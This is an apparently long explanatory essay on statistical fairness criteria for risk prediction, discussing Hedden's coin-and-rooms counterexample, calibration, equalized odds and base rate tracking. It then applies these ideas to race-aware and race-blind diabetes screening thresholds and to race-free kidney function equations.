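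Idaho's House Bill 118, proposed in 2019, would have required risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. It is hard to see how a tool could have met that requirement in a county like Broward without race-specific cut-offs, which invite a constitutional challenge, or scores made less accurate until the rates matched. In an essay for a 2026 collection, Narayanan judges that the wider movement for fair algorithms has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm, though he credits it with some fixes, including changes that British police made to a risk tool after complaints that it singled out people from poorer neighbourhoods.

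## Coins in two rooms: a perfect predictor that fails almost every criterion

Questions of principle are hard to settle with the Broward County case, because people can dispute the arrest data, the questionnaire and the courts. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, instead used an imaginary case in which the predictions are perfectly fair. They still fail ten of the eleven criteria Hedden surveys, even though the two groups have the same base rate.

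### Forty people and their coins

Each person in a population receives, at random, a biased coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A second random draw assigns each person to room A or room B. The task is to predict, before anyone tosses their coin, whose will land heads.

Hedden's algorithm gives each person a risk score equal to the number on their coin's label, so someone with a coin labelled 0.75 gets a score of 0.75. It predicts heads for everyone above 0.5 and tails for everyone below. This is a threshold rule applied to exact risks, where heads is the outcome and a prediction of heads is the flag.

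Room A has 12 people with 0.75 coins and 8 with 0.125 coins. Room B has 10 people with 0.6 coins and 10 with 0.4 coins. Suppose the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels. In room A, 9 of the 12 flagged people get heads, and so does 1 of the other 8. In room B, 6 of the 10 flagged people get heads, and so do 4 of the other 10.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
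| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% (3 of 10) | 40% (4 of 10) |
| False negative rate | 10% (1 of 10) | 40% (4 of 10) |
| Precision | 75% (9 of 12) | 60% (6 of 10) |
| Unflagged people who get tails | 87.5% (7 of 8) | 60% (6 of 10) |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
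| Overall error rate | 20% (4 of 20) | 40% (8 of 20) |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| People flagged per person who gets heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Each row below the base-rate row is a proposed fairness criterion, and the rooms differ on all ten. The impossibility theorems can't explain this, because they allow the criteria to hold together when base rates are equal, as they are here. The differences come from infra-marginality. Most coins in room A have a chance of heads far from 0.5, which makes them easy to predict, while those in room B have a chance close to 0.5.

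The algorithm is perfect only in that no other method could be expected to do as well. It still gets 12 of the 40 people wrong, so it is not a perfect predictor in the sense of those theorems.

### From one case to a general conclusion

For any of the ten criteria, the argument runs as follows:

1. The algorithm is perfectly fair to the people in both rooms.
2. It violates the criterion.
3. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, then the criterion is not a necessary condition of fairness.
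4. So the criterion is not a necessary condition of fairness.

The table establishes the second premise, and the third is true by the definition of "necessary". Critics therefore have to reject the first premise or show that the conclusion matters less than it seems.

By unfairness, Hedden means treating individuals unfairly because of the group they belong to. The algorithm doesn't use people's room assignments, and the labels aren't a proxy for them, because the assignments were random. Hedden adds that if the algorithm is *perfectly* fair, violating a criterion isn't even a small unfairness that something else could outweigh.

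One might object that nothing can be unfair here because nothing happens to anybody. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) holds that only decision systems are fair or unfair, since predictions by themselves have no consequences for people's lives. Hedden anticipated this objection and gave three replies. First, the objection concedes that the algorithm is fair. Second, some philosophers think that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it, as when a guest at a club assumes that a black man there must be staff. Third, one could attach prizes and fines to the predictions without creating any unfairness between the rooms. The third reply seems the strongest, because the prizes and fines would turn the predictions into decisions and the argument would still hold.

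Hedden concedes that the case is unrealistic. Race affects people's lives and the facts that courts know about them, while rooms have no effect on coins. Real groups with equal base rates probably also have similar risk distributions. If someone split these forty people at random into two rooms of twenty, this exact division would come up about once in 138 billion draws. The argument still holds, since it needs only one possible case. But because chance so rarely produces such a division, a large gap between two large groups is good evidence that something else has distributed the risks.

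Hedden's conclusion is also limited to predictions, so it doesn't amount to a defence of using a single threshold for every group. Hedden suggests that the best response to injustice may lie outside the predictions, for example in reparations, criminal justice reform or different thresholds for different groups. The analogy is a city that wants to reduce both traffic and inequality. It could charge everyone the same rush-hour driving fee and cut taxes for low earners, instead of designing a complicated fee to do both. Where no such second measure is feasible, Hedden accepts that there may be good reason to modify a fair algorithm or stop using it.

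### Why calibration survives

The eleventh criterion is calibration within groups, and the algorithm can't violate it. Every score equals the person's true chance of heads, so among people with a score of 0.6, the expected share who get heads is 60 percent in any room, no matter how people were sorted before the toss.

Calibration could not have failed this test, so passing it is no evidence that calibration is necessary. Hedden argues separately that calibration is "perhaps" necessary. If scores are not calibrated, the same score is evidence of different risks in different groups, and taking it at face value seems to treat people differently because of their group.

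Suppose instead that the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and each coin in room B a 0.3 chance. Calibrated scores then have to depend on the room, which conflicts with the view that a fair algorithm must ignore group membership. Hedden would keep calibration and reject that view. The same conflict arose with COMPAS, whose scores ignored sex and overstated women's risk of reoffending.

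### Long's case against equal false positive rates

The philosopher Robert Long also argued in 2021 that fairness doesn't require equal false positive rates. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) quotes his central point, which is that people a tool wrongly flags can complain about the mistake, but a higher false positive rate in their group doesn't show that being in the group put them at higher risk of it.

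In room B, 40 percent of the people who got tails were flagged, against 30 percent in room A. But no individual in room B faced a 40 percent risk of being flagged. The risk was 100 percent for people with 0.6 coins and zero for people with 0.4 coins, and it would have been the same for them in room A.

Long's other argument is about levelling down. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, gives the example of raising all white defendants' scores until their false positive rate matches that of black defendants. More white defendants then go to jail, and no black defendant is better off. In the coin case, the algorithm could match the rates by flagging one more person in room A who will get tails, without helping anyone in room B. This shows that equal false positive rates are not enough for fairness, but a defender could still hold that they are necessary and add a rule against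 levelling down. Long needs the first argument to show that they are unnecessary.

### People are not coins

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept that Hedden's argument works for coins but deny that it covers most algorithms. We can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but we can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so a court has to estimate the risk from what happened to similar people. They call the first kind of probability individual-based and the second group-based, and argue that the difference matters morally because people have some claim to be treated as individuals, which a group-based prediction goes against. Other considerations can outweigh that claim, but fairness may then impose extra conditions, such as equal error rates.

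*People are not coins* explains the logic with whales. Suppose someone claims that only whales that are blue are healthy, and then a healthy red whale of the alpha type is found. Being blue is not necessary for health in all whales, but it might still be necessary for whales of the beta type. In this analogy, Hedden's coins correspond to the alpha whale and tools like COMPAS to the beta whales. Hertweck (2023), summarizing the paper, concludes only that the criteria could still be necessary in some cases.

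The distinction is real, but it probably can't protect the criteria. Hedden had already given a version without coins, which works for any behaviour, such as reoffending, and any algorithm whose scores match people's true probabilities. If the people are assigned to two rooms at random, the error rates can differ between the rooms even though nobody is treated unfairly because of their room. Fleisher keeps the coins but has them made in factory runs, where every coin in a run has the same bias. Each coin's label then comes from past tosses of other coins in its run, so the labels are group-based, but the predictions seem just as fair as before.

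A better objection is that all these versions assume the scores are right. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, point out that nobody knows the objective chance that a defendant will reoffend, if there is such a thing. They suspect that this makes the coin case different in kind from the problems that equalized odds is meant for, though they leave the full argument for another time. They also cite Søgaard and colleagues, who object that Hedden's case is not a standard machine learning problem because nobody can test the predictor on a fresh sample.

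This objection has some force. Auditors compare error rates partly because they suspect that a model is wrong about one group more than another, and Hedden's case rules that out from the start. But while the objection supports using error rates to look for mistakes, it gives no reason to equalize them if the scores are accurate for both groups.

### Changing what counts as an error

Nielsen and Stewart cite David Gray Grant as a recent defender of equalized odds. The criterion is easier to defend if an error means being wrong about what was true of the person at the time of the decision, whatever happened later. Suppose a person qualifies for a flag by holding a coin with a better than even chance of heads. Someone whose 0.6 coin lands tails was then flagged correctly, just as a doctor can be right to treat a high-risk patient who would have stayed healthy without treatment. On this reading,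 Hedden's algorithm makes no errors in either room, so equalized odds holds.

In other problems, the fact being predicted is already settled before the decision. For example, a patient either already has a disease or doesn't, so the true chance is either zero or 100 percent. An algorithm that predicted from the true chance would then never make a mistake, so the counterexample can't be constructed.

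Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that fits this approach: people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, whatever their race or sex. The two rooms satisfy this principle if a coin's bias is what justifies a flag, but not if the way it lands is what counts. Most of the disagreement over Hedden's case is about which of the two justifies a flag, and for predictions that must be made before the toss, the bias seems the better answer.

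An auditor can't check the revised criterion from recorded data alone, because the data show who was rearrested but not each defendant's true risk. The revised criterion also still generally conflicts with calibration when base rates differ.

### Base rate tracking

Benjamin Eva proposed a different criterion in 2022, called *base rate tracking*. The average score in a group, minus the group's base rate, must be the same for every group. If a lender gives black applicants higher risk scores on average than white applicants, black applicants must default more often by the same margin.

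Hedden's algorithm passes, since the average score in each room is 0.5 and so is the base rate. In fact every calibrated score passes, because calibration makes the average score equal to the base rate. The reverse is not true. In a case of Eva's that Hu discusses, an algorithm predicts the risk of drivers from their credit scores alone, and the four groups are the same size:

| Drivers | Risk score | Actual rate |
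|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

The scores are not calibrated by age. Among drivers with a score of 5 percent, the old are safer than the young, and among those with a score of 10 percent, the young are safer. But both age groups have an average score of 7.5 percent and an actual rate of 3.75 percent, so base rate tracking holds. Eva considers the algorithm fair to both groups because the two discrepancies cancel out, and concludes that calibration is not necessary for fairness.

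Hu is rightly unconvinced. An old driver with good credit gets the same score as a more dangerous young driver, and the benefit to old drivers with bad credit does little to make up for this. Bad credit also doubles a young driver's score, even though credit doesn't predict risk among young drivers.

Base rate tracking can't be combined with equalized odds either. Nielsen and Stewart report a proof by Stewart and colleagues, for a version of equalized odds that uses average scores, and the result follows from a little algebra. Let a be the average score of people without the outcome, and let b be the average amount by which the scores of people with the outcome fall short of 1. In a group with base rate p, the average score is

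(1 − p)a + p(1 − b)

Subtracting the base rate leaves

a − p(a + b)

Equalized odds requires a and b to be the same in every group, and base rate tracking requires the whole expression to be the same. If the base rates differ, both can hold only when a + b is zero, which means every score is exactly right. Replacing calibration with base rate tracking therefore does not avoid the impossibility result.

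Base rate tracking has counterexamples as well. Fleisher imagines a city looking for homes with lead paint, which are more common among black homeowners. Because removing lead is cheap and missing it can poison children, the city gives every house the maximum score of 10 and treats them all. The scores fail both calibration and base rate tracking, but nobody has a reasonable complaint. Fleisher also reports a case from Grant in which a lender overestimates the risk of some black applicants, but only those so safe that they get their loans anyway. These cases show that a decision can be fair even when the scores behind it are skewed. They are less persuasive against a criterion for predictions, because a 10 for every house is in effect an instruction to treat it, and as an estimate of risk it would be false for most houses.

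*Reevaluating COMPAS* applied the criterion to the Broward dispute. It measured in four ways how far average scores departed from actual reoffending across ethnic groups, and found significant deviations with all four. The choice of measure matters because COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, which have to be converted into probabilities before they can be compared with a base rate.

### Beigang's attempt to reconcile the criteria

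In 2023, Fabian Beigang modified both of the conflicting criteria to try to make them more compatible. According to Fleisher, the modified versions use a matching procedure that resembles the idea of treating similar individuals similarly. Fleisher objects that the procedure relies on idealised assumptions that real cases often don't meet, and that the modified criteria are still open to counterexamples. Any matching by risk would produce no pairs to compare in Hedden's rooms, because no coin in room A has the same label as a coin in room B.

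Nielsen and Stewart add that Beigang misstated the impossibility theorem. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration conflicts with equal average scores across groups among people with the same outcome. Beigang's version replaces calibration with a weaker condition, that the same score goes with the same rate of the outcome in each group, even if that rate differs from the score. It also replaces equal averages with a stronger condition, that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in each group. Beigang's two conditions can both hold. In Nielsen and Stewart's example, two groups have base rates of two-thirds and one-half, and in both groups everyone with the outcome scores 0.8 and everyone without it scores 0.75.

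The correction is right, but the example gives little hope in practice. Anyone who knew how those scores worked could tell exactly who would have the outcome, so the predictor is perfect except for its labelling.

### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher agrees that none of the criteria is necessary or sufficient for fairness and proposes treating them all as evidence. A suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are neither necessary nor sufficient for guilt, since murderers can wear gloves and innocent people can own knives, but detectives still look for them. Similarly, a gap in false positive rates can be evidence of unfairness, and how strong that evidence is depends on what else one knows.

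This handles the counterexamples easily. Fleisher describes a case by Clinton Castro in which an agency gives free anger management counselling to defendants at high risk of violence. Men have a higher false positive rate, so a larger share of harmless men than of harmless women are offered help, and nobody who knows this would take the higher rate as a sign of bias against men. Conflicts between criteria are also less of a problem, because pieces of evidence often conflict. If a credit tool is meant to inform borrowers of how likely they are to repay, users should expect calibrated scores. Where base rates differ, they should also expect unequal false positive rates, so they learn nothing new from seeing that gap.

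Fleisher also explains that forcing the numbers to match can be useless because changing the evidence doesn't change what it is evidence of.

The account is harder to accept when Fleisher applies it to COMPAS. He thinks the gap in false positive rates outweighs the evidence of fairness from calibration, because a just system would have roughly equal rates. But an even-handed tool would have produced a similar gap in Broward County. Fleisher also says, more plausibly, that the gap points to past injustice, but the difference in rearrest rates shows this more directly, without any need to examine the tool.

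Hedden had already allowed that violations might be some evidence of unfairness, so the two positions differ mainly over calibration, which Fleisher treats as one more piece of evidence.

### Does fairness require calibration?

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on how people use the scores. Ann and Bob rely on a recommendation service that estimates how likely they are to enjoy a film. A good film is worth 1 to them, a bad one −1, and staying away 0. With a probability p of enjoying it, watching is worth

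p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, so they should watch whenever p is above one-half. Ann's scores equal the true probabilities. Bob's don't, because the service is worse at predicting for men, so he sits through films he should have skipped and misses some that he would have liked. If this happens to men in general, the service discriminates against them.

Equal error rates wouldn't fix this. Suppose the service makes the same number of wrong recommendations to men and women, but the men had a 10 percent chance of enjoying theirs and the women had a 40 percent chance. Each wrong recommendation leaves a man worse off by 0.8 on average and a woman by 0.2.

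The case shows that bad scores can wrong the people who use them, but calibration only partly explains why. Ann has exact probabilities, which is more than calibration requires. If all chances are equally common, a service that gave every film a score of 50 percent would be calibrated but no help to her. Bob would do as well as Ann even if his scores were all too close to 50 percent, as long as each was on the correct side.

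In Loi and Heitz's second case, a judge uses different cut-offs for men and women so that their error rates are equal. The resulting "high risk" flag means something different for each sex, so it violates calibration. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each defendant the judge wrongly keeps in prison, and conclude that neither sex is worse off. That holds only among defendants who would not reoffend. If 70 of every 100 women and 50 of every 100 men would not reoffend, and the judge wrongly holds 30 percent of them in each group, then 21 of every 100 women and 15 of every 100 men are wrongly in prison, so women are worse off when harm is averaged over all defendants. Mathematics can't determine which average should decide whether the judge discriminates.

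Others doubt calibration for different reasons. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people don't usually think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfair, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* suggests that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates defines algorithmic fairness.

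### What one person's score means

People usually value calibration because it is supposed to make a score "mean the same thing" for everybody. Hu calls this the Same Meaning picture and argues that it ignores an old difficulty in probability theory, the *reference class problem*. A person belongs to many groups, each group may have a different rate of the outcome, and it is often unclear which rate to apply to the person.

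Hu's example has eight equally large groups of people who all have a score of 8:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The scores are calibrated by race, since 80 percent of the black people and of the white people have the outcome, and they are also calibrated by age. But 92.5 percent of the men have the outcome, compared with 67.5 percent of the women. Emily is white, female and 20 years old. Her score of 8 means 80 percent based on her race or age, 67.5 percent based on her sex, and 70 percent based on all three. We can't tell from calibration by race which figure is right for her.

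Checking more groups helps, and methods known as *multicalibration* calibrate scores across many overlapping groups. But only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. For any other predictor, one can assemble a group of people it is wrong about. Hu adds a dilemma. To know that calibration gives scores the same meaning, one has to know the right groups for everyone. But anyone with a general method for finding those groups could look up each person's risk directly and wouldn't need calibration's assurance.

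Hedden's coins don't show the difficulty because each coin has only one relevant feature and a correct label. COMPAS shows it fully because its scores were roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. A judge who trusted the score because it meant the same thing for black and white defendants would still have overestimated the risk of most black women.

Hu says that calibration may have other justifications. A modest version of the original idea also seems correct. If a judge knows only a defendant's score and race, and the scores are calibrated by race, then the defendant's race gives the judge no reason to adjust the score. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the score is right for the defendant, or that it would stay the same if the judge knew more.

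### Spanning

Nielsen and Stewart take the opposite approach to Hedden. They assume that equalized odds is necessary for fairness and look for a part of calibration that is compatible with it. Their proposal, *Spanning*, requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in the group. If a quarter of a group reoffends and every member has a score above 25 percent, the scores exaggerate the group's risk and violate Spanning.

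Calibration implies Spanning, since a calibrated group's base rate equals its average score, which can't fall outside the range of its scores. Hedden's rooms satisfy Spanning because the base rate in each is 0.5, and the scores are 0.125 and 0.75 in one room and 0.4 and 0.6 in the other. Unlike base rate tracking, Spanning can hold alongside equalized odds when base rates differ and the predictor makes mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, two people have the outcome in a group of three, and two have it in a group of four. The algorithm gives a score of 1 to one person with the outcome in each group and 0 to everyone else. Both groups have a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of one-half, and their base rates, 2/3 and 1/2, lie between the lowest score, 0, and the highest, 1.

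One objection to Spanning is that it is too easy to satisfy. A developer could give one person in each group a 0 and another a 1, and every group would pass whatever its base rate. Nielsen and Stewart reply that they don't offer Spanning as a sufficient condition, and that a developer who assigns zeros and ones carelessly may violate equalized odds. They argue that the developer could be certain of meeting both criteria only by knowing in advance who will have the outcome.

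A developer could not guarantee equal error rates with a lottery, but could come very close in large groups. Suppose the algorithm ignores all the evidence and gives each person a score of 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin. In every group, about half the people without the outcome get a 1 and about half the people with it get a 0, so the error rates match except for chance. Every possible base rate also lies between the two scores. The algorithm passes both tests, even though it is useless for prediction.

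## Diabetes screening: parity that leaves both groups worse off

Screening for type 2 diabetes has real stakes, unlike Hedden's coin flips, and the person tested is also the person the test is meant to help. Pretrial detention, by contrast, jails one person to protect others. A patient who is screened gives up some time and a little blood, and benefits if the test finds the disease early enough to treat. Diabetes isn't infectious, and the United States could test every adult if doctors advised it, so testing one person doesn't affect anyone else. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who made this a main example in the 2023 version of their paper, point out that in such a case the best decision for each patient is also the best policy for the population.

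### Where the 1.5 percent threshold comes from

In 2021 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national advice on screening, recommended diabetes tests for adults aged 35 to 70 with a body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) of 25 or more. These standard cut-offs are the same for every race, although the Task Force also tells doctors to consider testing people from groups with high rates of diabetes at a younger age, and Asian Americans at a lower BMI. *Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States* (Aggarwal, Bibbins-Domingo and colleagues, 2022) modelled how common diabetes was in different groups, using data on 19,335 adults from NHANES, a federal health survey that includes laboratory tests. Among 35-year-olds with a BMI of 25, who only just qualify for a test, an estimated 1.4 percent of white Americans, 3.0 percent of Hispanic Americans,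 3.5 percent of Black Americans and 3.8 percent of Asian Americans had diabetes.

If a test is worthwhile for a white adult with a 1.4 percent risk, it should be worthwhile for anybody else with that risk. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the BMI at which 35-year-olds in the other groups reach the same risk. They found 20 for Asian Americans, 18.5 for Hispanic Americans and below 18.5 for Black Americans, though the estimates are imprecise (the range for Asian Americans ran from below 18.5 to 23). Doctors could also lower the starting age. The American College of Physicians' summary, *Tailoring diabetes screening by race, ethnicity may lead to earlier diagnosis* (2022), gives the equivalent ages for people with a BMI of at least 25 as 21 for Black, 23 for Asian and 25 for Hispanic Americans.

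Corbett-Davies and Goel express the same idea as a threshold rule, which is to test everyone whose risk is at least 1.5 percent. The threshold formula here becomes

t = cost of a test / benefit of early treatment

where the cost includes discomfort and lost working time as well as money. If early treatment were worth 50 tests, the threshold would be 2 percent. A threshold of 1.5 percent implies that treatment is worth about 67 tests. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, use a ratio of 70, which they chose to fit the 1.5 percent guideline. So the ratio comes from the official advice, and not from a separate measurement of what treatment is worth. Someone who values treatment differently should pick another threshold, but would still have no reason to pick a different one for each group.

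### Who loses when testing rates are equal

Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated risk from age, BMI and race for about 15,000 adults aged 18 to 70 in the same survey, and compared Asian and white Americans.

| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 11% | 9% |
| Tested at a 1.5% threshold | 81% | 69% |
| False positive rate | 79% | 67% |
| Thresholds that equalize testing | 2.2% | 1% |
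| Tested at those thresholds | 75% | 75% |

A false positive here is a person without diabetes who takes the test. Since about nine in ten people in each group don't have diabetes, the false positive rates are close to the overall testing rates.

The single threshold violates demographic parity and equal false positive rates by 12 percentage points each. To test 75 percent of each group, doctors would have to turn away Asian Americans with risks between 1.5 and 2.2 percent, who make up about 6 percent of Asian adults. They would also have to test white Americans with risks between 1 and 1.5 percent, about 6 percent of white adults, for whom the drawbacks of the test outweigh its benefits.

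These figures give the size of the loss if the people affected have, on average, risks in the middle of each range. Out of every 10,000 Asian adults, 600 would lose their test, and about 11 of those have diabetes. Early treatment for 11 people is enough benefit to justify about 740 tests, so the group loses more than it gains by avoiding 600. Out of every 10,000 white adults, 600 more would take a test, which would find seven or eight cases. Finding that many cases justifies only about 500 tests, fewer than the 600 added.

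If a test costs $100, as Coots and colleagues suppose, the average loss from parity is only about $1.40 per Asian adult and $1 per white adult. The loss is much larger for the 11 people whose diabetes goes undetected. Someone who cared only about Asian Americans would prefer the single threshold, and so would someone who cared only about white Americans. Economists call a policy like parity *Pareto dominated* because another feasible policy does better on every goal at stake. In Broward County, by contrast, equal false positive rates would have kept some black defendants out of jail, and one could argue about whether that was worth the extra crime.

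Equalizing false negative rates does no better. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) ran a similar analysis on about 18,000 people from the survey. More people exceeded the 1.5 percent threshold in this analysis (93 percent of Asian and 76 percent of white patients), but the pattern was the same. The threshold missed 1.7 percent of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1 percent of Asian patients with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9 percent for white patients and 2.5 percent for Asian patients would bring both rates to 0.7 percent, but doctors would then miss at least seven times as many Asian patients with diabetes.

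The single threshold assumes that a test is worth the same to everyone at a given risk, and there is some reason to doubt this. The survey's diabetes figures include people who already know they have the disease and so gain nothing from screening. According to ACP, 27.6 percent of Asian Americans with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with 12.5 percent of white Americans. If those shares held at every level of risk, an Asian patient with a 2 percent risk would have about a 0.55 percent chance of undiagnosed diabetes, compared with 0.25 percent for a white patient with the same risk. That would be a reason to use a lower threshold for Asian patients, whereas parity requires a higher one.

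### Why parity almost never holds by itself

Corbett-Davies and Goel prove that the best policy violates demographic parity and equal false positive rates for almost every set of risk distributions. If each group's risk distribution is drawn as a curve, the share of the group above the threshold is the area under the curve to the right of 1.5 percent, and demographic parity requires the two groups' areas to be equal. If they were equal and one Asian adult in a thousand then gained a little weight, moving their risk from just below the threshold to just above it, the areas would no longer match. Nearly any small change to either curve will break parity, and only a change of exactly the right size will restore it.

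"Almost every" has a precise meaning here. Suppose there are only m kinds of people, as defined by their group, their other traits and whether they have diabetes. A population is then a list of m shares that add up to 100 percent, or a point in a space of m − 1 dimensions. Parity adds one more equation. The populations that satisfy it form a thin slice of the space, like a line on a sheet of paper. A line has no area, so a point picked at random on the sheet has zero probability of being on it. The full theorem extends this idea to smooth risk curves, which need infinitely many dimensions. The argument for false positive rates is the same, except that the curves cover only people without diabetes.

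The theorem excludes thresholds of zero and 100 percent, because a policy that tests everyone, or no one, always satisfies parity. A policy that tests nearly everyone can come close to parity. *Clinical performance and health equity implications*, a study of the American Diabetes Association's 2023 screening advice, found that the advice made 83 percent of US adults eligible for a test, including 95 percent of people with diabetes or prediabetes. Neither that 95 percent detection rate nor the false positive rate differed by race overall, but the false positive rate was 73 percent. A rate that high may be acceptable for a cheap blood test, but it would not be acceptable for deciding whom to jail.

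Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that groups usually differ in their social and economic circumstances, and therefore in their risks, unless they were formed at random.

### A race-blind model and its hidden double standard

The risk estimates so far have used race, though many people would rather medical models didn't. A model can easily predict diabetes from age and BMI alone, but Asian Americans have more diabetes than white Americans of the same age and BMI, so the race-blind model underestimates risk for Asian patients and overestimates it for white patients. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that a threshold of 1.5 percent on these estimates is in effect a threshold of 1 percent for white patients and 3 percent for Asian patients.

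Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe two hypothetical patients. The first is a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5. The race-blind model estimates this patient's risk at 1.15 percent and recommends against a test, although about 2 percent of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. The second is a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5. The model estimates this patient's risk at 1.9 percent and recommends a test, although only 1.3 percent of white patients with that score have diabetes. Overall, nearly 14 percent of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9 percent of white patients would take one they didn't need.

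These thresholds of 1 and 3 percent are further apart than the ones that demographic parity requires. On Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' figures, the race-blind model would test a smaller share of Asian patients than of white patients, 79 percent against 85 percent, even though diabetes is more common among Asian patients. COMPAS's sex-blind scores held women to a harsher standard for the same reason.

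Screening rules that don't consider race have had this effect in practice. *Detecting Dysglycemia Using the 2015 United States Preventive Services Task Force Screening*, a study of patients at community health centers, found that an earlier version of the Task Force's criteria caught 54.5 percent of white patients who developed high blood sugar but only 37.7 percent of Hispanic and Latino patients who did. More of the minority patients developed it before 40 or at a normal weight, and so did not qualify for a test.

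Coots and colleagues tried a race-blind model that also included sex, waist size, family history of diabetes, income, health insurance and access to food, but its predictions were still wrong for the different groups. A second theorem by Corbett-Davies and Goel gives the general reason. If race still helps to predict the disease once everything else in the model is known, and some patients have risks around the threshold, no race-blind policy makes the best decision for everyone.

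But race is a crude category. *Prevalence of prediabetes and diabetes vary by ethnicity among U.S. Asian adults* found that, among patients in a Northern California health plan, diabetes was more common in Filipino and South Asian adults than in Chinese adults. A model that treats all Asian Americans alike therefore makes the same error as a race-blind model, on a smaller scale. Aggarwal and colleagues' sample was too small to check for such differences.

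### The case for race-free medicine

Critics of using race in medical models can accept all of these figures. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, argues that race is a social and political category that corresponds poorly to genetic ancestry. On this view, a calculator that asks for a patient's race leads doctors to think that the races differ biologically, when the real causes of differences in risk may be diet, poverty or discrimination. Patients may also trust their doctors less if they think their race affects their treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that these harms could outweigh the benefits of accuracy in some cases.

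Whether they do depends partly on how large the benefits are, and for diabetes screening Coots and colleagues found them surprisingly small.

| | Same advice with or without race | Average gain from using race, if a test costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

The average gain was only about $1.50 per person overall. It is this low partly because most patients' risks are well above or below the 1.5 percent threshold, so a better estimate doesn't change the advice they get. Also, the patients whose advice does change have risks close to the threshold, where the test's costs and benefits nearly cancel out. Dividing the average gain by the share of people affected gives about $48 per Asian patient and $23 per white patient among those whose advice changes.

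This also makes the parity example less damning than it first appears. The losses from parity and from leaving out race both fall on people near the threshold, so both are modest. If giving up a few dollars' worth of screening per Asian adult led to a real improvement in trust, leaving race out could be the better choice. But Coots and colleagues did not measure the effect on trust, and Asian patients, who lose the most per person, might reasonably want evidence of it first.

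Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, extended the analysis to statins for heart disease, preventive drugs for breast cancer and scans for lung cancer. Including race would leave the advice unchanged for 98 percent of people for statins, 97 percent for breast cancer drugs and 95 percent for lung scans. For statins, the race-blind model's benefit was equivalent to treating 388 of the right people per 10,000 at no extra cost, and using race added two more. They assumed that the existing race-aware models were accurate. Using race could make the estimates worse if those models are inaccurate, for example because doctors diagnose a disease more readily in one group than another. This is less of a worry for the diabetes survey, which tested people's blood.

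The gains from using race are much larger when there aren't enough tests or treatments for everyone who would benefit. If the country could test only the riskiest half of adults for diabetes, the cut-off would rise to about 6 percent. At that risk, the test's benefit to the patient, after subtracting its cost, is about three times that cost, so a patient who wrongly misses out loses a lot. Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would then benefit minority patients about ten times as much as it would without the limit on testing. If only the quarter of people with the highest heart risk could get statins, using race would raise the benefit to Black patients from about 533 to 613 per 10,000.

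Including race in a model can also make up for poor data. In a 2024 study, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson looked at records of family history, which can be less reliable for some racial groups. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* explains that a model using a patient's race can adjust for this difference without any assumption that the races differ biologically.

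### Kidneys, lungs and hearts

The best-known tool to drop race is the equation that estimates how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. Older equations gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result, which made their kidneys look healthier. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that this delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years. A new equation without race appeared in 2021. After twelve health systems around Philadelphia adopted it, 721 patients joined or moved up the transplant list, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that 63 of them received a kidney in 2023.

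The new equation doesn't increase the supply of kidneys, so other patients would have received those 63 transplants, and they are not a net gain. The change was an improvement if the old equation made Black patients look healthier than they were. If its estimates were right on average, the case for dropping race is weaker. Either way, small differences in a score matter most in this kind of rationing.

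*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the new equation unevenly. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations urged doctors and pharmacists to use race-free estimates for medication decisions too.

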